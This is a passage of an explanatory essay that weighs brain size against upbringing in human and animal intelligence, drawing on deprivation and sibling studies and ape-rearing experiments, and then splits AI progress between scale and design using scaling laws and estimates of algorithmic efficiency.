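Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis under 432 combinations of reasonable choices, such as which age groups to include and how to weight the studies. Every combination gave a positive correlation, from 0.10 to 0.37. The link is therefore well established, but researchers disagree about its size.

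Selective publication probably inflates the estimates. Published correlations averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, and Pietschnig and colleagues treat 0.24 as an upper limit. Poor intelligence tests lower the estimates. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 in studies with the best measures of general intelligence and 0.19 in those with good but weaker measures.

Test quality may also explain part of the difference between two results from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Nave and colleagues used a single short reasoning test and corrected for height and socioeconomic status, among other things. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into a general score. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives the correlation with brain size in 18,426 Biobank participants as 0.276. If that figure were right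 and a short test correlated at 0.7 with the ability it was meant to measure, we would expect a result of about 0.276 × 0.7 = 0.19, which is what Nave and colleagues found.

A correlation of 0.24 explains 0.24² = 0.058, or about 6%, of the variance in test scores. IQ tests are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average should score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above the mean, on average. This effect is far too small to predict any particular person's intelligence.

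The link with schooling is even weaker. Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between brain volume and educational attainment. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are bigger brains smarter?* (2019), this amounts to about five more months of education for each extra "cupful" of brain.

### What sibling comparisons rule out

People with larger brains might score higher because something else affects both brain size and scores. Children from richer families, for example, may be better fed and better taught. Researchers can correct for family income, but only as well as they can measure it, and they can't correct for influences they haven't thought of.

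Comparing siblings controls for many of these influences at once. Full siblings have the same ancestry and usually grow up in the same home. If the sibling with the larger brain still tends to score higher, differences between families can't be the reason. James Lee and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 and found that the link persisted within families, though it was modest.

Siblings still differ in ways that could affect both brain size and test scores. One may have had a serious illness or a difficult birth. They also inherit different selections of their parents' genes, and a gene could affect size and scores by separate routes. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci* finds 92 genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence, mainly in pathways that regulate cell growth. Such a gene might enlarge the brain and also improve its connections, in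 which case the effect of the better connections would be wrongly attributed to size.

Mendelian randomization uses gene variants to test whether one trait causes another. Chance decides which variants a child inherits from each parent, so researchers can treat variants that enlarge the head as a natural experiment and check whether they are also associated with higher intelligence scores. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* finds that they are, and concludes that the relationship is causal.

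But *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* applies the method in the other direction and finds that cognitive ability affects the volume inside the skull. That is hard to take literally in adults, whose skulls have stopped growing. The method works only if the chosen genetic variants affect the outcome solely through the supposed cause. Genes that affect brain size and ability by separate routes violate this assumption and could produce an apparent effect in both directions.

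The sibling results make it more likely that extra brain volume itself helps people a little, but they don't settle the matter.

### The puzzle of the sexes

Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no differences in average intelligence. This is more puzzling because brain volume does predict intelligence scores within each sex, with Pietschnig and colleagues finding a correlation of 0.26 among healthy men and the same correlation among healthy women.

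With a human average of 1,460 g, a 10% difference in brain mass is about 146 g. If the standard deviation is 125 g, a round figure within a realistic range of roughly 100 to 150 g, men's brains are about 1.2 standard deviations larger than women's. We would then expect men to score about 4 points higher (1.2 × 3.6), but they don't.

One possible explanation is that men have larger bodies, and part of their extra brain tissue may serve the body without improving test scores. Caspar and colleagues mention an extreme case in southern elephant seals, in which male brains average 1,431 g and female brains 899 g. Body size can't explain the whole link between brain size and test scores in people, because Nave and colleagues still found a correlation after correcting for height. But some brain tissue could serve the body while some improves reasoning.

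*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests instead that several features of brain structure, function and connectivity compensate for the difference in brain size between the sexes. This is plausible, since a smaller brain might have shorter connections or a larger share of grey matter, but the explanation is incomplete until someone shows which features compensate and by how much. Caspar and colleagues note that studies using indirect measures of neuron number, rather than total volume, do find that these measures predict ability markedly better in one sex than in the other.

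The tests themselves may also contribute, because test designers have traditionally removed or balanced questions that strongly favour one sex, which pushes the averages together. Whichever explanation is right, the slope within each sex does not correctly predict the difference between the sexes.

### Extending the slope to chimpanzees

The human slope fails much more badly between species. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 449 g, which is 1,011 g less than the human average. With a standard deviation of 125 g, that is 8.1 standard deviations, so the predicted gap is

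8.1 × 3.6 ≈ 29 IQ points.

This would give the average chimpanzee an IQ of 71. The figure would be 64 with a standard deviation of 100 g and 76 with one of 150 g. People with scores in this range can usually hold a conversation and learn to read, which no chimpanzee can do.

The prediction is too small partly because chimpanzees differ from humans in wiring and upbringing as well as brain size. It may also be too small because brain volume is a noisy measure of neuron number within a species. People with the same number of neurons may have brains of quite different volumes, which would weaken the link between volume and scores if scores depend on neuron number. The difference in neuron number between humans and chimpanzees is far too large for this noise to hide.

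IQ is also the wrong scale for the comparison. It ranks people against other people, so a 15-point difference doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability outside the human range.

### From small differences to large ones

Even if the whole human correlation were causal, many curves would fit it. One possibility is that each extra 125 g of brain adds 3.6 points. Another is that the first extra 125 g adds 3.6 points, but equal percentage increases in brain size add equal numbers of points. For a brain 250 g above average, the first rule predicts a gain of 7.2 points and the second 6.9, a difference no study of people could reliably detect. For a brain three times the human average, they predict gains of 84 and 48 points. The human data also don't rule out a curve that levels off just above the largest human brains, or one that becomes steeper there.

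As the rectangles showed, size can matter even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose people's brains varied three times as much in size, with the same 3.6 points for each 125 g and everything else unchanged. The variance due to brain size would be nine times as large, and its share of the total would rise from about 6% to about 35%, although each gram would matter as much as before.

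## What happens to a capable brain in a poor environment?

Nearly everyone in the brain-scan studies grew up with language, a family and some schooling. To learn what those things contribute, we need to study people who grew up without them. In a passage from his 2017 essay that MIRI quotes, Chollet made the sweeping claim that children who grow up outside human culture "don't develop any human intelligence".

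Chollet used the claim to argue against rapid self-improvement in AI. He reasoned that if intelligence needs a brain, a body and an upbringing that develop together, then the environment limits how much improving the brain alone can achieve. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Severe deprivation in early childhood can greatly reduce a person's abilities, and some of the loss lasts into adulthood. But an ape gains far less from a human upbringing than a child does, so the brain matters too.

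### Why feral children are weak evidence

Chollet's evidence was feral children, who supposedly become like animals and can't learn language after they return to society. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* also brings up feral people to question whether humans are much smarter than animals.

The best-known early case is Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. The physician Jean Itard taught him for about five years. Victor learned to recognise some written words but hardly spoke. Philippe Pinel, a leading psychiatrist of the time, thought Victor had been disabled from birth. If Pinel was right, Victor's parents may have abandoned him because of his disability, and we can't tell how much of his condition came from living alone.

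Genie, the best-documented modern case of a child raised in extreme isolation, was 13 when social workers in Los Angeles discovered her in 1970. Her father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life and beaten her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. It is unclear how much of this was due to isolation, because hunger and violence could also have harmed her, and her father believed she was disabled before he locked her away.

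Only a handful of cases like these exist, and some of the most famous, such as the two Indian girls said to have been raised by wolves, are probably invented. Nobody tested any of the children beforehand. Even taken at face value, the cases don't fit Chollet's description well, because Genie did learn to communicate with words.

Better evidence comes from two large groups of Romanian orphanage children whose surroundings changed for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

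### Foster care by lottery

Researchers had known for decades that children who leave institutions at an older age tend to have lower IQs, as *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* recounts. But families may choose the healthiest children first, in which case the children left behind would have scored lower anyway.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project removed this problem by assigning children to care at random. The researchers screened 187 children under 31 months old in the city's six institutions for abandoned children and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes (Nelson, 2007). They then drew numbers from a hat to decide which half of the remaining 136 would go to foster families and which would stay in institutional care. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and paid 56 foster families themselves.

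Many institutions of this kind have few staff per child and little talk or play, and all the children eat, sleep and use the toilet at fixed times. The researchers also tested children from the same maternity hospitals who lived with their own parents.

| Average score | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
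| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

The scores at 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022). The children took a different test at each age, so the gaps between groups at the same age are more informative than changes in one group's score over time. A score that falls from left to right doesn't mean that the group lost ability.

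At 18, the foster-care group was 9 points ahead after a statistical adjustment (p = 0.026). Because a lottery assigned the children to groups, this is good evidence that moving to a family caused the advantage. The true benefit of family life is probably larger, because the researchers compared the children by assigned group, wherever they later lived. Only 20 of the 68 children assigned to institutional care were still in institutions at 54 months, and all but 13 had moved to families by age 18. The 9 points therefore mostly measure the benefit of moving early rather than later.

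Foster care closed only about 9 points of the 30-point gap between the institutional group and the children who had always lived with their parents. We can't conclude that deprivation permanently cost the children the other 21 points, because the lottery didn't decide who entered an institution. The abandoned children weighed an average of about 2.8 kg at birth, compared with 3.3 kg for the others, and their mothers may have had worse care in pregnancy.

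### Does an early move matter most?

Children who joined foster families at a younger age did better:

| Age at move to foster care | Average score at 42 months | Average score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| 18 to 24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| 24 to 30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Over 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Children who moved earlier had also spent longer with their foster families by the time of each test, so these figures could reflect time in foster care rather than a deadline at the second birthday. Nelson tried to separate the two explanations by comparing early and late movers after roughly equal time in foster care (about 18 and 16 months). The early movers scored 89.6 and the late movers 83.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

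The pattern was still faint but visible at age 18, when each month of delay was associated with a score about 0.8 IQ points lower. Age at the move explained only 6% of the variation in scores within the foster-care group, and the lottery hadn't determined that age. Nelson preferred the simpler reading that an earlier move is better, without a sharp cut-off at age two.

Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care observed in early childhood statistically accounted for about half of foster care's effect on IQ. Better nutrition or schools could also have contributed, since the researchers didn't assign those separately. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that the foster-care group also coped better with the demands of everyday life.

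### Smaller brains in adulthood

The other group of Romanian children left the institutions completely when British families adopted them after the communist government fell in 1989. *Early severe institutional deprivation* describes the conditions they had lived in as poor to appalling, with little food, stimulation or personal care. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of these children. They had spent an average of 12.5 months in deprivation, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*.

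Many of the children adopted from Romanian institutions arrived with severe delays but had caught up substantially by the age of six. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) compared brain scans of 67 of these adoptees, taken more than 20 years after the adoptions, with scans of 21 British adoptees who had never lived in such institutions. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.57% smaller on average. Within the Romanian group, each extra month in an institution was associated with a further 3 cm³ (0.27%) reduction in brain volume.

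Their average IQ was also about 11 points lower than the British adoptees', although most were in the normal range by adulthood. Smaller brains statistically accounted for about half of this gap, but this probably overstates the effect of volume alone. Their brains were 1.13 standard deviations smaller, and the ordinary correlation between brain volume and test scores predicts a difference of 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, or about 4 points in total. Deprivation probably also harmed their brains in ways that total volume doesn't measure.

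Severe childhood deprivation may affect the brain's wiring. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* found that several long fibre bundles were smaller in deprived adoptees, even after allowing for total brain volume. One was the left arcuate fasciculus, which reaches further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. There was no sign of changes in the fine structure of any bundle.

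How long these children stayed in institutions was not decided at random, so something else could explain why those who stayed longest had the smallest brains. Mackes and colleagues found that the link remained after they corrected for height, birth weight and genetic variants that affect head size. Poor nutrition is harder to rule out. About 69% of the adoptees were badly underweight when they arrived. The link between weight on arrival and adult brain volume narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the researchers had no records of what the children had eaten.

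A randomised trial in Jamaica separated the effects of food and stimulation more clearly. Researchers gave children with stunted growth extra nutrition, extra stimulation, both or neither for two years. *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years* (Walker, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the stimulation brought cognitive benefits that were still present three decades later. This makes it more plausible that the lack of attention and play, as well as the lack of food, harmed the Romanian children.

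If deprivation caused the difference in brain volume, then a poor environment in the first years of life can leave a person with a smaller brain as well as less knowledge, so scale and environment aren't fully separate inputs.

### What a year of school adds

Ordinary differences in upbringing have smaller effects than living in an orphanage. Schooling is the easiest of these differences to study, but children who score well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in education longer, so a link between schooling and scores doesn't show that schooling raises them. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled studies that had tried to account for this. According to the summary in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, it used 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and found that an extra year of education raised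 scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points.

The size of the gain depended on the type of study. The largest estimate, 5.23 points, came from studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, according to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*. These children are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of lessons.

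Other studies, of laws that made children stay at school longer, found an average gain of 2.06 points. One of the best examples comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change in different years, so researchers could compare young men of similar age who had faced different rules. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school from the military service tests of more than 100,000 men, as *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes.

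The smallest estimate, 1.20 points for a year of higher education, came from comparing people with the same earlier test score who then studied for different lengths of time. *A formal model* criticises this method. Every test score is partly luck, and someone who goes to university after a mediocre score is more likely than others with that score to have had a bad day. That person will tend to score higher next time even if university adds nothing. The estimated gain shrinks when the analysis allows for this.

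Each estimate applies to one extra year of school at a particular age, and gains from different years may overlap or fade, so we can't multiply 5 points by 12 years and conclude that school adds 60 IQ points. It is also unclear how much school improves general reasoning rather than the particular skills that tests measure. But these studies make it very likely that basic schooling has a real effect.

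Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, examined whether some children benefit from school more than others. Among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, two years of schooling affected test performance more than differences in family status or in a genetic score for cognitive ability had since birth. The benefit did not detectably depend on either of these, so in this group the effects of environment and genes were closer to additive than multiplicative.

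### Learning a first language late

Many deaf children have grown up without a usable language in families that fed and loved them, so their histories come closer to isolating the effect of language. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born.

In 1993, the psycholinguist Rachel Mayberry compared deaf adults who had all begun learning American Sign Language in late childhood. Some had been deaf from birth and had known almost no language until then, while others had lost their hearing after learning English normally. Both groups had been signing for decades, but those who had learned English first were much better at recalling long, complex sentences in sign. Later work by Mayberry and colleagues found that early signers also learned English better than people who had had no early language. Early experience of any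 language seems to make it easier to learn another.

Some causes of deafness, such as meningitis, can also damage the brain, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Deaf people without other disabilities usually score in the normal range on nonverbal reasoning tests, so a person can miss much of the benefit of early language and still reason well about shapes and patterns.

The greater loss may be access to what other people know. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) ties human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which depend on language and especially on writing. Someone who struggles with complex sentences will have trouble learning from such a community, however well they reason.

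Children don't always need adults to give them a complete language. When Nicaragua brought deaf children together in new schools in the late 1970s and 1980s, their teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success. The children combined the gestures they had used at home into a shared system, and younger children who joined later gave it a richer grammar. Much of what became Nicaraguan Sign Language came from the children, but they needed each other's company to create it.

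### Sensitive periods and rewired ferrets

A sensitive period is a stage of development when an experience affects the brain more than the same experience would later. The classic evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of each kitten's eyes shut for its first months of life. When they opened the eye, it worked, but few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens were nearly blind in that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had little effect.

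Closing one of a kitten's eyes damaged that eye's connections to the cortex more than closing both eyes did. This suggests that the two eyes compete for cells in the cortex, and that when only one eye is closed, the open eye takes over cells the closed eye would have used.

Sensitive periods don't always end completely. Babies born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens, usually see best if surgeons operate in the first few months. But some Indian children who had the operation years later learned to recognise objects and faces, although their vision stayed blurred.

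Experience can also partly determine what a region of cortex does. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed this with ferrets, which are born while fibres from the eye are still growing into the brain. The researchers removed the places where these fibres normally end and cut the input from the ear to the auditory thalamus, the relay for hearing. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

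Cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. To test whether the ferrets could use these signals, the team rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the animals to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only where the normal half would process it. When a light later appeared where only the rewired half could process it, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights.

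The auditory cortex was still not as good at vision as the visual cortex. Its map of angles was less orderly, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Visual input had changed the region's function and some of its fine wiring, but the layers and cell types had already developed without it.

### Apes in human homes

If human abilities came mainly from a human upbringing, an ape raised the same way should acquire many of them. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months with their slightly older son, Donald. Gua learned to drink from a cup and eat with a spoon. At first she obeyed more spoken commands than Donald, but he overtook her, and she never learned to speak.

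Keith and Cathy Hayes went further in the late 1940s with another chimpanzee, Viki. They raised her from infancy and trained her intensively to talk, sometimes moving her lips into position by hand. After years of training, she could whisper about four words, including "mama" and "cup". Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, so this was an unfair test of whether they can learn language.

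Later researchers used signs or symbols instead. The most successful ape was Kanzi, a bonobo whom the primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh studied from the 1980s. Researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother, Matata, to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. She learned very little, but the infant Kanzi picked up several symbols by watching and eventually used a few hundred. When he was eight, the team gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too strange for him to have learned the response by routine. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

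Matata had grown up in the wild and started training as an adult, so the contrast with Kanzi may reflect a sensitive period in apes too. But a comparison of two animals can't establish this, because Kanzi may have been unusually gifted. Kanzi's own messages were mostly short requests, while the girl went on to speak in full sentences.

| | Human surroundings | Deprived or wild surroundings |
|---|---|---|
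| **Human brain** | Full language, reading and arithmetic. Average IQ of 95 at 18 among Bucharest children who grew up with their parents. | Average IQ of 65 at 18 among Bucharest children assigned to institutional care. Words but little grammar for Genie after near-total isolation. |
| **Ape brain** | A few hundred symbols and the understanding of simple spoken requests for Kanzi. No conversation or reading in any ape. | Simple tools and some local habits among wild chimpanzees. No known language like ours. |

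Only a human brain in human surroundings develops the full set of human abilities. The table can't show whether a brain's size or its wiring matters more, because apes differ from us in both. It also understates how much a childhood in the wild would harm a human, since staff in the Bucharest institutions still sometimes spoke to the children. A wild chimpanzee, unlike an orphan in an institution, grows up in surroundings that suit its species.

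The most direct comparison is between Gua, a chimpanzee, and Donald, a human child. They lived in the same house with the same adults, but Donald gained far more from it than Gua did. Across species, then, brain and upbringing combine more like a product than a sum.

This is consistent with the schooling study by Judd and colleagues. Extra height adds almost as much area to a rectangle 10 units wide as to one 11 units wide, and a difference that small could go undetected in noisy data from children. The difference becomes obvious only when the widths are far apart, as they are between species.

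### What does dependence on upbringing prove?

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the fact that an ability requires an input doesn't show that the input contains most of the ability. A car won't move without its key, but very little of the car's engineering is in the key.

Yudkowsky argues that if something is always present while a species evolves, the species tends to acquire genes that rely on it, since no individual gains anything by managing without it. Human children have always grown up around other people, so their brains may need signals from other people to develop normally, just as the visual cortex needs light. He suggests that if one child in ten had grown up in darkness, evolution could have produced a substitute for light, such as a retina that sends simple made-up shapes to the brain.

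Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina and help to organise the connections between eye and brain. Evolution can evidently provide some of the input a developing brain needs without relying on the environment.

Nelson's account of the Bucharest children fits Yudkowsky's argument well. He writes that mammals need an "expectable" environment, which includes, for example, patterned light, ordinary speech and responsive caregivers. Taking these away does great harm, but the harm doesn't show how much information they contained. The apes Gua and Viki had much of a human upbringing but acquired only a little human ability, which is evidence against the idea that the ability comes mostly from the upbringing. The Nicaraguan children, who built much of a language with no fluent signer to copy, are further evidence against it.

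Yudkowsky expects the visual cortex to contain a lot of genetic machinery that makes it better at vision than generic cortex. The ferrets' rewired auditory cortex was indeed worse at vision, but it learned enough to suggest that much of the cortex's learning machinery is general.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to reading, algebra or science. These are too recent for humans to have evolved to depend on them, and a child who is never taught algebra will almost certainly not reinvent it. This knowledge is stored outside the brain, as Chollet says. Yudkowsky accepts this for the game of Go, where he thinks even the most talented person could not work out enough alone to beat a professional. But he points out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. People may need a large store of knowledge passed down from others that a different kind of learner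 could rebuild quickly, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

Chollet is therefore right that a capable brain needs suitable surroundings, but his conclusion also requires surroundings to be the bottleneck, so that a better brain in the same place would achieve little more. This was false in the Kelloggs' house, where Donald's human brain let him gain far more from the same home than Gua, a chimpanzee, did. Chollet could reply that our surroundings limit human brains even though they don't limit those of apes. He predicts that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person. Comparisons between children and apes can't test that prediction, because they include no brain better than a human one.

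## In AI systems, how much progress comes from scale and how much from design?

AI developers can test the effects of scale and design more directly than anyone can with human brains, because they can train one design at many sizes on similar text, or several designs at one size. Their results show that models improve smoothly as they get larger, provided the training data grow too. By one estimate, about half of the yearly gain in the best models' scores comes from better methods and data, and the rest from larger training runs, but the share from methods and data could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths. Scale and design are also hard to separate because the most valuable design change, the move to Transformers, seems to bring most of its benefit at large scale.

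### What larger models and more text each add

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 Transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For each model they recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that links loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

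L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the equation again. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the results too coarsely. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20:

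L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so increasing either one tenfold requires ten times as much compute.

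| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10× | 2.333 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10× | 2.328 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 10× | 2.290 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100× | 2.131 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | Unlimited | 2.173 |

With ten times the compute, a developer does better by increasing both model size and training data about 3.2-fold than by using all the extra compute to increase one of them. The last two rows show how data limit the gain from size. A model of unlimited size trained on 20 billion tokens would predict worse than a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion. Size also limits the gain from data, since even unlimited text could not bring the 1-billion-parameter model's loss below 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174.

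The law adds the effects of model size and data, unlike the rectangle, where extra width added more area when the height was greater. In the formula, making the model ten times larger cuts the loss by 0.197 regardless of how much text it has. But the loss due to limited data remains, and each further tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by less than half as much as the one before.

Model size and the amount of training data may interact more than a formula that adds their separate effects allows. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs in which large models had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, because those models did much worse than the additive formula predicts. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that includes an interaction between size and data, and it fits better in most of the paper's comparisons. On one data set, its error in predicting the performance of larger models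 was about a third of the additive formula's.

The practical advice has held up better than the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it under various changes to the method. Still, the equation describes one stage of training for one family of designs, and it predicts loss rather than the ability to do a job.

### Lower curves and steeper curves

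Developers can improve a design so that it needs, say, a third of the compute to reach any given loss. This shifts the curve of loss against compute by a constant factor, so a university laboratory gains as much as a large company.

Other changes make the curve steeper, so the saving grows with scale. Suppose the avoidable loss (everything above E) falls in proportion to C<sup>−0.05</sup> in an old design and C<sup>−0.10</sup> in a new one, where C is training compute. Suppose also that the two are equally good at 10<sup>16</sup> operations. To match the old design at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the new one needs only 10<sup>18</sup>, a hundredfold saving. To match it at 10<sup>22</sup>, the new one needs 10<sup>19</sup>, a thousandfold saving. In general, if the exponents are p and q and the curves cross at C<sub>0</sub>,

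saving = (C / C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1 − p/q</sup>

In this example, the saving grows tenfold between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> operations, although nobody has invented anything new. A researcher who compared models from different years, each larger than the last, could easily mistake that growth for the effect of new inventions.

### Which innovations did which

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in using training compute between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible.

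Researchers began with a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the method that adjusts the parameters or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions for all the changes since the older LSTM design gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured reduction was a factor of 7.9, apparently because the effects of some improvements overlap.

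An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token in its context. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its curve of performance against compute was steeper. Removing the main improvements made to Transformers since 2017 shifted that curve but barely changed its slope.

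The second change they identified whose benefit grows with scale is a different balance between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Hoffmann's correction, which shifts compute toward text, requires no new machinery. It saves more as models get larger, because the two recommendations differ more at larger sizes.

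Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a large 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations:

| Change | Saving in compute | Does it grow with scale? | Share of the total, counted in multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | Yes | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | Yes | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | No, as far as they could measure | 12% |
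| All together | About 3,360× | | |

The 352-fold figure is the least secure. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The 2023 figure therefore extrapolates the trend to more than 100,000 times the compute of any LSTM in the study. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two steepening changes still made up most of the total when they altered the difference in slope by 25% in either direction. The ranking therefore holds under modest errors in slope, but it may not hold if the curve bends at large scale.

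Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Better data or many small, untested inventions could explain the gap, or Ho's estimate could be too high.

If the slopes are roughly right, the measured rate of progress depends on which design a researcher uses as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no yearly progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, but seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs.

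The split between scale and design matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that such forecasts usually calculate capability by multiplying algorithm quality by training compute. It also describes an extreme case where better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Under the usual assumption, an AI that invents better algorithms can advance quickly on the same computers, but in the extreme case a lack of compute soon limits its progress.

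The paper's claim that Gundlach's evidence is conclusive against the simple product is too strong, because the experiments used such small models. But a University of Chicago team reached a similar view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. They reviewed past work and found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. An invention that looks unimpressive in a small model may never be tested in a large one, where its value would show.

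### How much of each year's progress is design?

To split progress between compute and everything else, we need a measure of capability that works across many years of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose single capability scale the first section described, uses this equation:

capability = k ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues, who also wrote this paper, estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. They then calculated how quickly b had risen among the best models, and got 0.297 capability units a year. Dividing one by the other gives the yearly saving in compute:

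e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

So the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about sixfold each year. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for 0.297 / 0.55, or 54%, of the gain. We can calculate this share only because the equation adds the two contributions. The equation also assumes that better methods never change k, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

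The estimate of k also varies widely between model families. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement, and the rest is attributed to better methods. The first two LLaMA families give savings of about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, partly because it measures something else. For each of several scores on a public index, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach that score and fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across scores is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

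This is catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher, in a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That saving required a teacher that had already been trained, so it does not show that anyone could have reached a new level of capability with so little compute.

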